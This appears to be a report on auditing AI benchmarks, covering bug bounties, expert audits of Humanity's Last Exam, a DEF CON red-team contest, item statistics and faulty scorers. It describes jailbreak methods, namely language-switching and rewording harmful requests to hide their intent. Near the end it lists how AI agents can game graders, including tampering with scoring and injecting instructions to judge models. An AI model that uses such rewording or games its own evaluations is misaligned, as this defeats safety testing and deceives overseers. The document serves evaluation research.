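*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes PeerBench, which combines several of these methods and exists as a prototype. Contributors write private tests with scoring programs and seal them with a hash before any model takes them. Each registered model takes each test once. Reviewers see small, randomly chosen portions of the live tests as images, which are harder to copy than text. When PeerBench retires a test, it publishes everything, including the models' replies and the reviews.

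Outsiders can eventually check every item, but Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. A model that arrives later takes a partly different set of tests, so its score is hard to compare with earlier ones. Its developer may also have seen some of the current tests when an earlier model took them. The fairest solution is to test all the models at the same time and never reuse the items, but this requires a constant supply of good new tests and makes models from different rounds hard to compare. The prototype instead scores new models immediately, despite some risk of contamination.

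PeerBench also depends on contributors to keep their own tests secret. Its designers hope to deter cheating by comparing scores across contributors and confiscating deposits from those who misbehave. A contributor who secretly helped one developer might go undetected if the advantage was small.

The way PeerBench rates its reviewers is a more serious problem for adversarial review. A reviewer's reputation depends on how closely their ratings match the consensus, and reviewers can see each other's ratings of the same test. The only reviewer to notice a wrong answer key would lose reputation by giving the test a low rating. In a cryptographic contest, someone who alone found a flaw could publish the attack and take the credit.

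Release after retirement is also unsuitable for some safety benchmarks because, unlike maths problems, their items can remain harmful. A retired jailbreak prompt, for example, may still work on models that people are using. Owners of these benchmarks can publish the harmless items and let auditors check the others against the published hash.

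## Calling for outside reviewers and judging their reports

A cryptographer who breaks a candidate in a NIST contest gets a published paper and may eliminate a rival's design, but showing that a benchmark question has the wrong answer does much less for anyone's career. Benchmark owners therefore usually have to ask for reviewers, offer them something in return, and say in advance what they will accept as a fault.

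### What to settle before the call

The owners should first state the claim that reviewers may attack. The developer of the invented chatbot announced that it was safe for public release, but that claim is too vague to test. A better claim would be that a model scoring 90 or more refuses at least 85% of harmful requests of six listed kinds, sent as single messages in English. A reviewer can test this by writing 200 new requests of those kinds and counting the refusals.

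The owners then define what counts as a valid finding. For this claim they could accept a wrong label, a reply that the scorer misreads, a bug in the harness, a batch of near-identical prompts, or a kind of request that the claim covers but the prompts omit. Each report needs evidence that someone else can check, such as the saved reply and the command that scored it. The owners should also accept reports arguing that the claim itself is badly chosen, since Bernstein traced some failures of cryptographic contests to the organisers' requirements.

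With a closing date, reviewers know how long they have and the owners have a fixed set of reports to count. NIST allowed about nine months for comments on the five AES finalists. Rewards should rise with the effect on scores, so that reporting a scorer bug that changes results by 20 points pays more than reporting a mislabelled prompt that changes them by one. Owners could also pay a small fee for a documented search that found nothing, because they would otherwise rarely hear about such searches.

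The report form can be short. It should have fields for the benchmark version, the item or file, the evidence, the steps to reproduce the fault, the reporter's estimate of its effect on scores, and any tie to a company whose models the benchmark ranks. Reporters should also state whether they used an AI model to find the fault and who checked the result.

In return, the owners commit to a deadline. They might acknowledge a report within a week and rule on it within 60 days, after which the reporter may publish regardless of the ruling. Without a deadline, owners can suppress an awkward report by never answering it.

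The benchmark's authors shouldn't judge the reports, because accepting one means admitting a mistake and perhaps recalculating published scores. They can explain why they chose a label, but other people should decide, and at least one judge should know the subject. When the dispute is over whether a good model should refuse a prompt, two judges can rule separately before they discuss the case, and a third can break ties.

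The owners should publish the rejected reports with the judges' reasons, so that outsiders can tell whether the judges were fair and later reviewers don't repeat the work. To limit contamination, they can publish item numbers and short reasons immediately and share the full text only with auditors until the benchmark is retired.

### The bounty on Humanity's Last Exam

The best-documented attempt at something like this involved Humanity's Last Exam, which tests ability, not safety. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it from questions by nearly 1,000 contributors and offered $500,000 in prizes for the best ones. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, describes the selection. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write a question that several leading models would get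 wrong. About 13,000 questions succeeded and went to human reviewers with graduate degrees.

This filter tends to keep questions whose official answer is wrong, because a model that answers them correctly is marked as having failed. Suppose 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer and all of them passed. They would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 questions that passed, or 16%. Human reviewers would then have to catch them, but Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) told reviewers for *Humanity’s Last Exam* that they didn't need to verify a question's full explanation if this would take more than five minutes.

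The organisers expected some errors and opened a bug bounty the month after they announced the benchmark. According to Scale AI, they wanted reports of major errors that affected the validity of questions and answers, and wouldn't pay for typos. Anyone aged 18 or over could enter, except people in excluded countries and the two organisations' own staff, contractors and affiliates. If several people reported the same error, the first got the reward. The bounty closed on 21 March 2025.

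The call had a clear scope and a closing date, and the organisers promised a public list of the bugs under review and those rewarded. It otherwise gave reporters little protection. The organisers alone decided which reports were valid, how serious they were and what to pay, and could reduce or revoke a reward at any time. They promised payment within 30 days of validating a report but set no deadline for validating it.

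Reporters also could not post questions or errors in public, and anyone who did was disqualified. This helped to keep corrected answers away from models, but the terms were unclear about how long the ban lasted. One clause forbade publication without written consent, while another forbade it only until the organisers had a reasonable time to fix the problem. Parts of the terms seem to come from a software bug bounty, since they exclude faults that require "specific user credentials" and ban attempts to reach personal data.

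On 3 April 2025 the organisers finalised the benchmark at 2,500 questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that they removed every error that bounty hunters had correctly flagged. They also removed questions that models could answer with a simple web search, and filled some of the gaps from a reserve pool. The models' scores stayed about the same. The announcement doesn't give the number of reports or errors removed, and readers can't infer either from the change in the benchmark's size, because the organisers made all these changes together.

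### What later audits found

The bounty missed many faults. FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed answers that looked wrong while testing its agents on the chemistry and biology questions. It then audited the 321 text-only questions. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*, says the auditors used an agent called Crow and independent subject experts. They judged that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

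FutureHouse's exact figure was 29%, plus or minus 3.7 points, or about 93 questions. That margin doesn't seem to match ordinary sampling error, which would be about five points for a random sample of 321 and zero for a complete count of the text-only questions. It may instead reflect uncertainty in the auditors' verdicts.

FutureHouse's published examples vary in strength. One question asks how long a pharmacist may keep a single-dose ampoule after opening it in a sterile environment, and the official answer is one hour. FutureHouse and an outside expert read the pharmacy standard as giving that limit for vials only, so that the contents of an ampoule should be used at once, which would make the official answer wrong.

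Another question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter, and gives the answer as oganesson. FutureHouse replied that people have made only five atoms of it, that theory predicts it is a solid, and that papers on the Earth's composition don't count it. This is a fair complaint about a trick question, but someone could still defend the answer. In a third case, FutureHouse couldn't find a source for the claim that adult snakeflies feed on nectar, which casts doubt on the answer but doesn't contradict it.

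Phan and colleagues, who created the benchmark, responded by having experts review a subset of its biology, chemistry and health questions. They estimated the rate of expert disagreement at about 18% for that subset and 15.4% for the whole benchmark. The 18% rises to 25% if a single dissenting expert is enough to flag a question.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 HLE questions in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its explanation. Several leading models then tried each question eight times, and the team compared their answers with the official one. An internal panel passed only 668 questions unchanged. For questions that looked repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections and the panel chose or combined them, which produced another 1,143 usable questions. The remaining 689 stayed in doubt. These counts come from the third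 version of the paper and differ between versions, so anyone who quotes them should name the version.

| Who checked | Which questions | What counted against a question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | 321 text-only, chemistry and biology | Published research contradicts the answer | 29% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health subset | Experts disagree with the answer | 18% |
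| Phan and colleagues | The same subset | One expert disagrees | 25% |
| Phan and colleagues | Whole benchmark | Experts disagree with the answer | 15.4% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | The panel did not pass it unchanged | 73% |

### Why the rates differ

Much of the gap between 18% and 29% comes from the rule for counting objections. Suppose three experts check each question independently, and each wrongly objects to 5% of right answers and notices 60% of wrong ones. If one objection is enough to flag an answer, the check flags 94% of the wrong answers but also 14% of the right ones. If two experts must object, it flags 65% of the wrong answers and under 1% of the right ones.

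A single reviewer's objection justifies rechecking a question but is weak grounds for calling it wrong. According to Phan and colleagues, FutureHouse's method was closer to counting a question as wrong if even one reviewer objects. Under that rule, their own estimate of the error rate is 25%, just below FutureHouse's range of 25.3% to 32.7%. The two checks also covered different sets of questions and used different criteria. An expert may accept an answer from memory even though a published paper contradicts it.

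Phan and colleagues also argue that 18% is in line with other difficult benchmarks, and that doctors often disagree about complex health questions. These points may explain the rate, but they don't make the scores more reliable. The organisers required contributors to write questions with unambiguous answers that experts in the field accept, and a question that experts disagree on doesn't meet that standard, whoever is right. For chemistry and biology, I would treat roughly a fifth to a quarter of the answers as doubtful.

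The 73% from Zhai and colleagues is a different kind of figure. Their panel passed a question unchanged only if it saw no serious risk of ambiguity, and it classed questions in subjects without firm standards of proof as doubtful. More than half of the 19 kinds of defect they list concern the written explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score.

Their test of eight models gives a better idea of how many faults affected scores. Accuracy rose by 7 to 10 points on the corrected benchmark overall, and by 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. If both scores cover the same questions and only the faulty ones contributed to the rise, the faulty share is the overall gain divided by the gain on faulty questions. That is between 7/40 and 10/30, or roughly 18% to 33%, which fits the other audits much better than 73% does.

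The gain may be somewhat overstated. Comparing official answers with the models' answers draws attention to questions where the two differ, and correcting those can only raise the models' scores. A wrong official answer that the models share is less likely to be noticed. The experts made the final decisions, which reduces this bias but does not remove it.

Errors of this size could change rankings. On Scale Labs' leaderboard for the original questions, only about two points separate the models in second and sixth place, so a correction that adds seven points to one model's score and ten to another's could easily reverse their order. The organisers now maintain a separate version, HLE-Rolling, which they keep correcting with help from outside experts.

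FutureHouse and Alibaba, where Zhai and colleagues work, both build AI systems and test them on this benchmark, so they had a reason to look for correct answers it marked wrong. Companies have no such reason to audit a refusal benchmark whose scorer is too lenient.

### Paying for evidence against a model card

A contest in August 2024 came closer to a review of safety claims. At DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas, the AI Village offered cash for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A second model, WildGuard, enforced OLMo's safety rules. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an account by the entrant who won the prize for the best single submission.

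Entrants had to show that the model behaved worse than described in its model card, a document that sets out a model's abilities and limitations. According to the card, for example, the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. One bad reply was consistent with that claim, so entrants needed to find a kind of question on which the model failed more often than the card allowed. A panel of judges ruled on their reports.

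The winner didn't realise at first that he was supposed to attack the card. He began with a prompt that got past the safety rules by switching between languages, and earned a small bounty after the judges asked for more statistics. On the second day the organisers added a harder tier, which required a substantial flaw and hundreds of samples. They also banned submissions in other languages, because the judges had struggled to grade replies in Japanese and Korean. He understood what the target was after talking to an organiser.

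The demand for hundreds of samples makes sense. Suppose the model refuses only 90% of toxic questions about left-handed people. In a test of 20 such questions, it would refuse about 18. But a model that refuses 95% would refuse 18 or fewer about 26% of the time, so the test can't reliably distinguish the two rates. With 300 questions, the expected counts are 270 and 285, and a model that refuses 95% would almost never refuse as few as 270.

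Selective reporting can mislead the judges even when samples are large. An entrant who tests 20 groups of people and reports only the worst has a 64% chance of finding at least one that fails a 5% significance test, even if the card is right about all of them. To guard against this, judges can rerun the test on fresh questions about the reported group.

The winning entrant looked for a use that the card didn't cover and chose legal advice. He first got the model to agree with common legal fallacies, but someone had to read each reply closely to see whether it misstated the law. He then asked about laws that didn't exist, such as a Nevada bill on "AI Sanitation", and the model summarised them. Any summary of an invented law is false, so the judges could recognise a failure at a glance.

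He submitted 8 such prompts. The judges replied that the report was promising but needed 20, so he added 12 more. The Allen Institute's model card now warns that the model may give professional advice by accident, and that this advice doesn't replace a qualified professional.

Besides accepting or rejecting reports, the judges evidently coached entrants, asked for more data and rewrote the rules while the contest was running. This improved the winning report, but it could be unfair to people who had entered under the earlier rules or had less contact with the organisers. A winner is also likely to remember the process favourably. A benchmark's owners could avoid some of these problems by running a small trial first and publishing a sample report that would earn the top reward.

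The winner concluded that safety evaluations need subject experts, including lawyers if the question is whether a model should give legal advice. He also warned that statistics on a model card can mislead, because a 95% refusal rate across all toxic questions may not hold for the questions that one company's customers will ask.

### Permission to test and to publish

The DEF CON organisers directed the winner to a paper on coordinated flaw disclosure for AI. This kind of disclosure adapts a practice from software security, where a researcher reports a fault privately and the company gets time to fix it before the public learns about it. Companies that run such programmes often offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow the rules.

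The terms for Humanity's Last Exam included no such promise. The organisers reserved the right to disqualify anyone at their sole discretion and to take further legal action if necessary. They treated submitted reports as their own property and gained a permanent right to publish reporters' names. A researcher who disagreed with a ruling and wanted to publish the evidence would have had to work out which of the two confidentiality clauses applied.

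A safe harbour for benchmark review could be short. The benchmark's owners would promise not to sue reviewers who follow the stated rules, and would let them publish their findings once the deadline for a ruling has passed. For dangerous items, the owners could limit publication to the nature of the fault and its effect on scores. Reviewers would keep the rights to their own reports.

Owners of safety benchmarks still can't give reviewers permission on behalf of the companies whose models the benchmarks test. To check how the invented benchmark scores real replies, a reviewer has to send 80 harmful requests to a chatbot, and the chatbot's developer may suspend the reviewer's account. The owners can reduce the need for this by giving reviewers saved replies or by using open-weight models that reviewers can run themselves. For any other testing, the owners would have to get the developer's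 agreement before the review starts.

### Estimating the faults nobody has found

When a review closes, the benchmark's owners know how many faults reviewers found but not how many remain. They can estimate this if two teams search the same benchmark independently, by counting the faults that both teams found. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way. They catch, mark and release some fish, then see how many in the next catch are marked.

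Suppose the first team finds 30 faults and the second finds 24, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the faults in the benchmark, then its 24 are 40% of the total:

total = 30 × 24 / 12 = 60

Between them, the teams found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different faults, so about 18 remain.

The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. With nine faults in common, the estimated total would be 80, and with 15 it would be 48. Chance alone could easily cause a difference that large, so the owners should report a range. A standard approximation for these numbers gives a 95% interval from about 42 to 75, so anywhere from zero to more than 30 faults could remain.

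A more serious problem is that the teams may think alike. Suppose the benchmark contains another 40 faults that neither team could notice, perhaps because they concern legal terms and both teams are made up of programmers. The counts are still 30, 24 and 12, and the estimate is still 60, but the true total is 100. The calculation covers only faults that both teams had some chance of finding.

The same thing happens in a milder form when some faults are easier to spot than others. Suppose there are 40 obvious faults and 60 subtle ones, and each team finds 60% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each team finds 24 + 6 = 30 faults. On average they share 14.4 obvious faults and 0.6 subtle ones, or 15 in total, so the estimate is 30 × 30 / 15 = 60, but there are 100 faults. The estimate is too low because both teams mostly found the obvious faults, which made their searches look more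 thorough than they were. It would probably be far too low if both teams used the same AI model to screen the items.

Other mistakes push the estimate up. If one team checks the burglary prompts and the other checks the rest, their reports will have almost no faults in common, and the formula will give a total that is far too high. False alarms also inflate the estimate, since two teams rarely report the same one. The judges should therefore rule on every report, and decide which reports describe the same fault, before anyone does the calculation.

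The rules of a bounty can also distort the data. If only the first person to report a fault gets paid, as with Humanity's Last Exam, people have little reason to submit one they think someone else has already reported. Reports then overlap less, which makes the benchmark appear to have more undiscovered faults than it does. Owners who want to estimate how many faults remain should keep reports sealed until the closing date and pay something for duplicates.

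They can also test the estimate with a third team from a different background. If the 42 known faults are 70% of the total, about 14 of every 20 valid faults the new team finds should already be on the list. If only eight are, the same formula gives a total of 42 × 20 / 8 = 105, and the first two teams probably missed the same kinds of faults.

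## Testing the questions and labels

A reviewer with a benchmark's files can check three things, each of which needs a different method: whether each answer is right, whether a model could reach it without the ability the benchmark tests, and whether the item resembles the danger it is meant to represent.

### Wrong answers, shortcuts and unrepresentative items

The simplest fault is a wrong answer in the key. MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, has a question that asks which of four properties is not a classic goal of computer security. The right choice is correctness, but the key gives availability. Other questions have more than one defensible answer. In a problem from GSM8K, a set of school maths exercises, Ezra has read 300 books, twice as many as Ahmed, and decides to read 150 more. The key gives their total as 675, which assumes that Ahmed also read more and still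 has half as many as Ezra. If Ahmed read no more, the total is 600. Both examples come from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025). Someone who knows the subject can find such faults by reading the question and its answer.

A question can also be labeled correctly but give away its answer. Developers use WMDP-Bio, a benchmark of 1,273 multiple-choice questions, as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reported that the longest of the four options was correct in 42% of the benchmark's questions, compared with the 25% expected if length were unrelated to correctness. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested three models on the answer options without the question text. All three picked the right answer on 405 questions, or about 32%.

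The three models got some of those 405 questions right by luck. Models that guess independently among four options will all be right once in 64 tries on average, but similar models tend to make the same guesses, and if their guesses were always identical, all three would be right once in four tries. The number of questions with a real shortcut is probably between about 115 and 390, depending on how alike the guesses were.

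If all 405 questions have a shortcut, a model with no knowledge of biology could score 49% by using the shortcuts and guessing on the other 868, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. A developer who had removed dangerous knowledge from a model would also see its score fall much less than it should. Any reviewer can easily test for this by deleting the question text and checking whether models still beat chance with only the answer choices.

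The hardest fault to prove is that an item doesn't represent the harm it is meant to test. AIR-Bench, the refusal benchmark behind the exposure figures for Claude 3 Sonnet, includes a request in mock-Australian slang for a graphic-novel character, a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur". The item is supposed to test whether a model will write an ethnic stereotype. Models that didn't know "bird" can mean a woman wrote about actual birds and got better safety scores as a result. To find faults like this, a reviewer has to compare the item with the intended harm, because checking the answer key won't reveal them.

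### Finding suspicious items from the scores

AIR-Bench has 5,693 items, too many for most reviewers to read. People who design school exams can choose which questions to read first by finding those that students who do well on the rest of the exam tend to fail, since these questions may be faulty. The same method works with models in place of students.

The usual measure is the item-to-rest correlation. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) defines it as the correlation, across models, between the score on one item and the total score on all the other items. It runs from −1 to 1, and a value near or below zero is a reason to examine the item.

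Suppose six models are tested on five of the harmless prompts from the invented refusal benchmark. A model should answer all five, but the key wrongly marks item 5, the question about killing a frozen program, as one to refuse. A 1 means the model's behaviour matched the key.

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Total without item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
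| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Item-to-rest correlation | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.66 | −0.47 | |

Model A answers everything, so it loses only the point for item 5. Model F refuses everything, and item 5 is the only one it gets "right". With x for a model's score on the item and y for its total on the rest, the correlation is

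r = Σ(x − mean of x)(y − mean of y) / √(Σ(x − mean of x)² × Σ(y − mean of y)²)

For item 5, the mean of x is 0.5 and the mean of y is 2. The products in the numerator add up to −2, and the two sums of squares are 1.5 and 12, so r = −2 / √(1.5 × 12) ≈ −0.47.

The total has to leave out the item being tested, because any item correlates with a total that includes it. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) uses the item-to-rest correlation for this reason. In the example, including item 5 in the total would raise its correlation from −0.47 to −0.13 and partly hide the fault.

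Six models are too few for this correlation to prove anything. Of the 20 ways to give three of the six models a point on item 5, five produce a correlation of −0.47 or lower. An item unrelated to the others would therefore have a correlation this low a quarter of the time.

### The Stanford audit of nine benchmarks

Truong, Tu and colleagues, a team at Stanford University, justify this kind of flagging from the common practice of reporting a single average score. Suppose that the average holds all the information in a model's answers about its ability, and that for a given ability the answers are independent of each other. It then follows that the chance of a right answer is

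P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

where θ is the model's ability and z is the item's difficulty. This is called the Rasch model. The chance rises with ability on every item, so apart from luck, no two items should correlate negatively. If an item does, either it is faulty or the benchmark measures more than one thing.

For their main audit, they used tetrachoric correlation, a relative of the item-to-rest correlation. It treats each right or wrong answer as a hidden continuous score that did or didn't pass a threshold, and estimates how closely the hidden scores on two items are related. They averaged this estimate over all the pairs that included a given item, then ranked the items by their averages. The answers came from 40 to 91 models per benchmark on HELM, a public leaderboard. All nine benchmarks except AIR-Bench test ability.

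Experts then checked the 50 most suspicious items in each benchmark. Two licensed medical professionals reviewed the medical questions, a native speaker reviewed a set of Thai exams, and one of AIR-Bench's original authors reviewed AIR-Bench. On the benchmark where flagging worked best, 42 of the 50 items (84%) were faulty. Stanford HAI's news article *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) presents 84% as the result across all nine benchmarks, but the paper reports it as the highest rate for any single benchmark.

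The value of flagging depends on how many faults a reviewer would find without it. When Truong and colleagues had people inspect the first 100 GSM8K questions in order, about 30 were faulty. One had a wrong answer, one was ambiguous, and the other 28 had faults in the scorer, which for example accepted "15" but not "15.0". A reviewer who read any 50 of these questions could expect to find about 15 faults, nearly all of them in the scorer. An expert who knows that a question looks suspicious may also be more likely to find fault with it. Mixing in unflagged questions, without saying which they were, would have made this a better test.

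The audit still found 16 invalid GSM8K questions that an earlier team had missed when it marked 88 of 997 as invalid. Such faults can matter a great deal when models score close together. After the earlier team's corrections, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest on GSM8K to second place.

### What flagging misses

Flagging can't find a fault that affects every model in the same way. If all the models get an item right, or all get it wrong, its scores don't vary and the correlation is undefined. *EduArt* (2026), an art history benchmark, left 40 of its 871 items out of this analysis because every model answered them correctly. The problem is worse for refusal benchmarks, since most current models refuse nearly all openly harmful prompts.

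An item with a wrong answer in the key can still show a positive correlation. If the better models share the popular misconception behind that answer, or trained on the answer key, they score well on the item. Shortcuts are also hard to detect this way, because a more capable model is often better at spotting them.

The method also assumes that a benchmark measures one thing. On the invented benchmark, an overcautious model does well on the 80 harmful prompts and badly on the 20 harmless ones, while an overly helpful model does the reverse. All 20 harmless prompts could therefore correlate negatively with the rest even if every label is right. A reviewer should analyse the two groups separately, as in the table above.

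Truong and colleagues found that flagging became more accurate as they added models and organisations, and they recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Most outside reviewers couldn't afford to run that many. They can start from *Fantastic Bugs*, Stanford AIMS Lab's public release of results for 180 models on 21,905 items, though its highest-scoring models date from 2024.

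Even with enough models, a flag on an item may reflect its wording more than its content. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) measured how well the same maths problems separated strong models from weak ones in several languages. The problems' rankings on this measure barely agreed between languages, with an average correlation of 0.10.

### Rewording AdvBench and HarmBench

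A benchmark of harmful requests can fail to represent how people misuse models even if every label is right and all the items correlate well. Golchin and Wetter (2026) argue in *Intent Laundering* that AdvBench and HarmBench, two of the most widely used sets, have this problem because their prompts depend on alarming words and phrases, such as "steal" and "without getting caught", that real wrongdoers would rarely type.

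They first looked at the prompts without running any models. Over 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts were nearly identical to another prompt, as measured by a program that rates how similar two sentences are in meaning. At a looser setting, only about 11% were unlike all the others, compared with nearly 94% in a GSM8K sample of the same size. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates, 16% at the looser setting, though the matching GSM8K sample had only 3.5%.

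For the main experiment, the researchers kept one prompt from each group of near-duplicates, which left 207 from AdvBench and all 200 from HarmBench's standard set. A language model rewrote each prompt to remove the alarming wording but keep the harmful purpose. Ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, received both versions, and a judge model rated the replies. A reply to a reworded prompt counted as a failure only if it was both unsafe and detailed enough to use. They later repeated the test on StrongREJECT, a third set of harmful prompts, with one of the ten models replaced.

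| Dataset | Prompts | Average failure rate, original wording | Average failure rate, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% |

Every model failed on at least 70% of the reworded requests, so a claim that these models were reasonably safe, based on the original scores, would not have held for those requests.

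Three human experts checked the judge on 100 randomly chosen replies. It agreed with their majority verdict 90% of the time on whether a reply was unsafe and 94% on whether it was practical. The experts agreed with each other less often, 82% of the time on safety and 77% on practicality. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because if 85 of the 100 replies were unsafe, a judge that called every reply unsafe would have agreed with the experts 85% of the time. But even an error rate of 10% or 15% can't explain a rise from 4% to 88%.

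A bigger gap is that the experts rated the replies but didn't separately check whether each reworded prompt still asked for the same thing. The check covers this indirectly, because the researchers told the judge to rate a reply as safer if it no longer served the original purpose. But GPT-5.1 both wrote the new prompts and judged the replies, so it might overlook its own changes of meaning. Golchin and Wetter also work for Labelbox, a data-labelling company that could benefit if developers lost faith in free public datasets.

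### Whether the fault lies in the datasets or the models

The same numbers could reflect a weakness in the models. Ten models mostly failed to refuse reworded requests that a person who understood them would refuse. Golchin and Wetter present their rewriting as a way to get past a model's refusals, which makes it red-teaming. The rewriting also changed more than individual words, so the missing alarm words may not explain the whole rise.

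Evidence is mixed on how strongly alarming words affect refusals. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which such words made models refuse safe requests. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) used unaltered public prompts and found that refusals depended more on whether a request was harmful than on whether it contained alarming words (regression coefficients of 5.12 and 2.20).

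Researchers could help separate the explanations by testing models on harmful requests that state their purpose openly but in neutral language. If models refused these, alarming words did not produce the good scores on AdvBench, and the models' weakness is that they don't recognise a disguised purpose. If models complied, the good scores were due in large part to the dataset's wording.

The model rankings are better evidence against the datasets than the averages are. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o tied for the best result on the original AdvBench prompts, with no failures. On the reworded prompts, GPT-4o was second-best and Gemini 2.5 Flash was the worst of the ten. On HarmBench, the same two models tied for first on the original prompts and took the bottom two places on the reworded ones. Across all ten models, the rank correlation between original and reworded results is about 0.2 on AdvBench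 and −0.1 on HarmBench. If the original scores measured a general tendency to refuse harmful requests, they should have at least weakly predicted which models would do better on disguised ones.

Ten models are a small sample, and seven of them failed on five prompts or fewer in the original AdvBench scores, so chance could easily have changed the order of those seven. But a benchmark that can't distinguish most of the models it tests is also a poor basis for calling one safer than another. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), a statistical audit of HarmBench, found that no single underlying tendency could explain how the models in its sample responded to the prompts.

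Both explanations are probably partly right, and how much the datasets' flaws matter depends on the claim being made. A low failure rate on AdvBench is evidence that a model refuses openly worded harmful requests, which is useful to know because some people do ask openly. It doesn't support claims about how the model responds to people who hide what they want, and that group is likely to include the most dangerous users.

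### How many items to read

Flagged items are a good place to look for faults, but to estimate how common faults are, a reviewer has to draw items at random from the whole benchmark and read each one with its answer.

Suppose a reviewer reads 100 random items and finds no faults. If a share p of all the items is faulty, the chance of this is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The largest p that would still produce a clean sample at least 5% of the time comes from

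(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

The reviewer can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the fault rate is below about 3%. In a benchmark of 12,000 items, that could still mean about 360 faulty ones. For any sample with no faults, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of items read, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 items. If the reviewer finds four faults in 100 items, the best estimate is 4%, but the rate could be as high as about 9%.

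These limits assume that the reviewer recognises every fault. A reviewer who notices only 60% of faults, as in the earlier example of three experts, can rule out only fault rates above about 5%. Two people should read each item in subjects where specialists disagree. In Humanity's Last Exam, specialists disagreed over roughly a fifth of the biology, chemistry and health answers they checked.

The limit also applies only to the benchmark as a whole. If the 100 items are spread evenly over 12 kinds of hazard, each kind gets about eight, and finding no faults in eight items is consistent with a fault rate of up to 31%. To establish the same limit for one hazard, such as biological weapons, a reviewer needs to draw 100 items from that category.

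## Testing the scoring and the test environment

A benchmark with perfect items and labels still gives wrong scores if its harness or scorer is faulty. Reviewers can find some of these faults without running a real model.

### Programs that do nothing or guess

The easiest test to run is a program that returns an empty reply to every item, which should score zero on most tests of ability. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that such a program passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, which tests how AI agents handle customer-service requests, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the rules and decline, but the scorer gives the same credit to a program that does nothing.

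A program that does nothing should score above zero on a refusal benchmark, because not helping is usually the right response. In the invented benchmark, it scores only 20, because an empty reply contains no stock refusal phrase and the scorer records it as help. A program that replies "I'm sorry" to everything scores 80. Owners should publish these scores next to the models' results so that readers can see that a model scoring 82 is only two points ahead of a one-line program.

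Another way to test the scorer is to run a program that picks answers at random. With four options, it should get about 25% right even if the answer key is full of mistakes, so a much higher score points to a fault in the scorer or harness. On a test as long as WMDP-Bio, which has 1,273 questions, it would rarely score above 27.5% by chance. For example, a scorer that looks for the correct letter anywhere in the reply would accept "Answer: B" when the right answer is A, because the word "Answer" contains an A. If the key uses the four letters equally often, random answers in this format would score about 44%.

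Reviewers should also run the reference solutions, which ought to get full marks. If one fails, either the solution is wrong or the scorer rejects correct work.

### How BenchJack attacks a benchmark

These simple programs can't detect grader gaming, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting the scorer instead of doing the task. AI agents have many ways to do this because they can write files and run code in the test environment. BenchJack, an automated auditor built at the University of California, Berkeley, searches for them before a model under test finds them. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack's three main steps.

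BenchJack first reads the benchmark's code to work out where the agent runs, where scoring happens, and where the scorer reads anything that the agent could have written or changed.

It then scans the code for eight classes of flaw, which its developers derived from past cases of grader gaming. Ordinary code-checking tools find flaws that follow a fixed pattern. A coding agent looks for the rest, such as logic errors, and records the location and severity of each flaw.

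| Class of flaw | What goes wrong | Benchmarks where it was a main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the scorer share an environment, so the agent can interfere with the scoring | 4 |
| Answers within reach | The agent can get at the reference answers | 2 |
| Running the agent's text | The scorer executes something the agent wrote as code | 2 |
| Judge manipulation | Text in a reply can act as an instruction to the judge model | 0 |
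| Loose text matching | The scorer accepts replies that merely contain the right words | 1 |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The scorer checks something easier than the task, or skips the check | 1 |
| Trusting the agent's output | The scorer relies on results that the agent could have altered | 4 |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't require | 0 |

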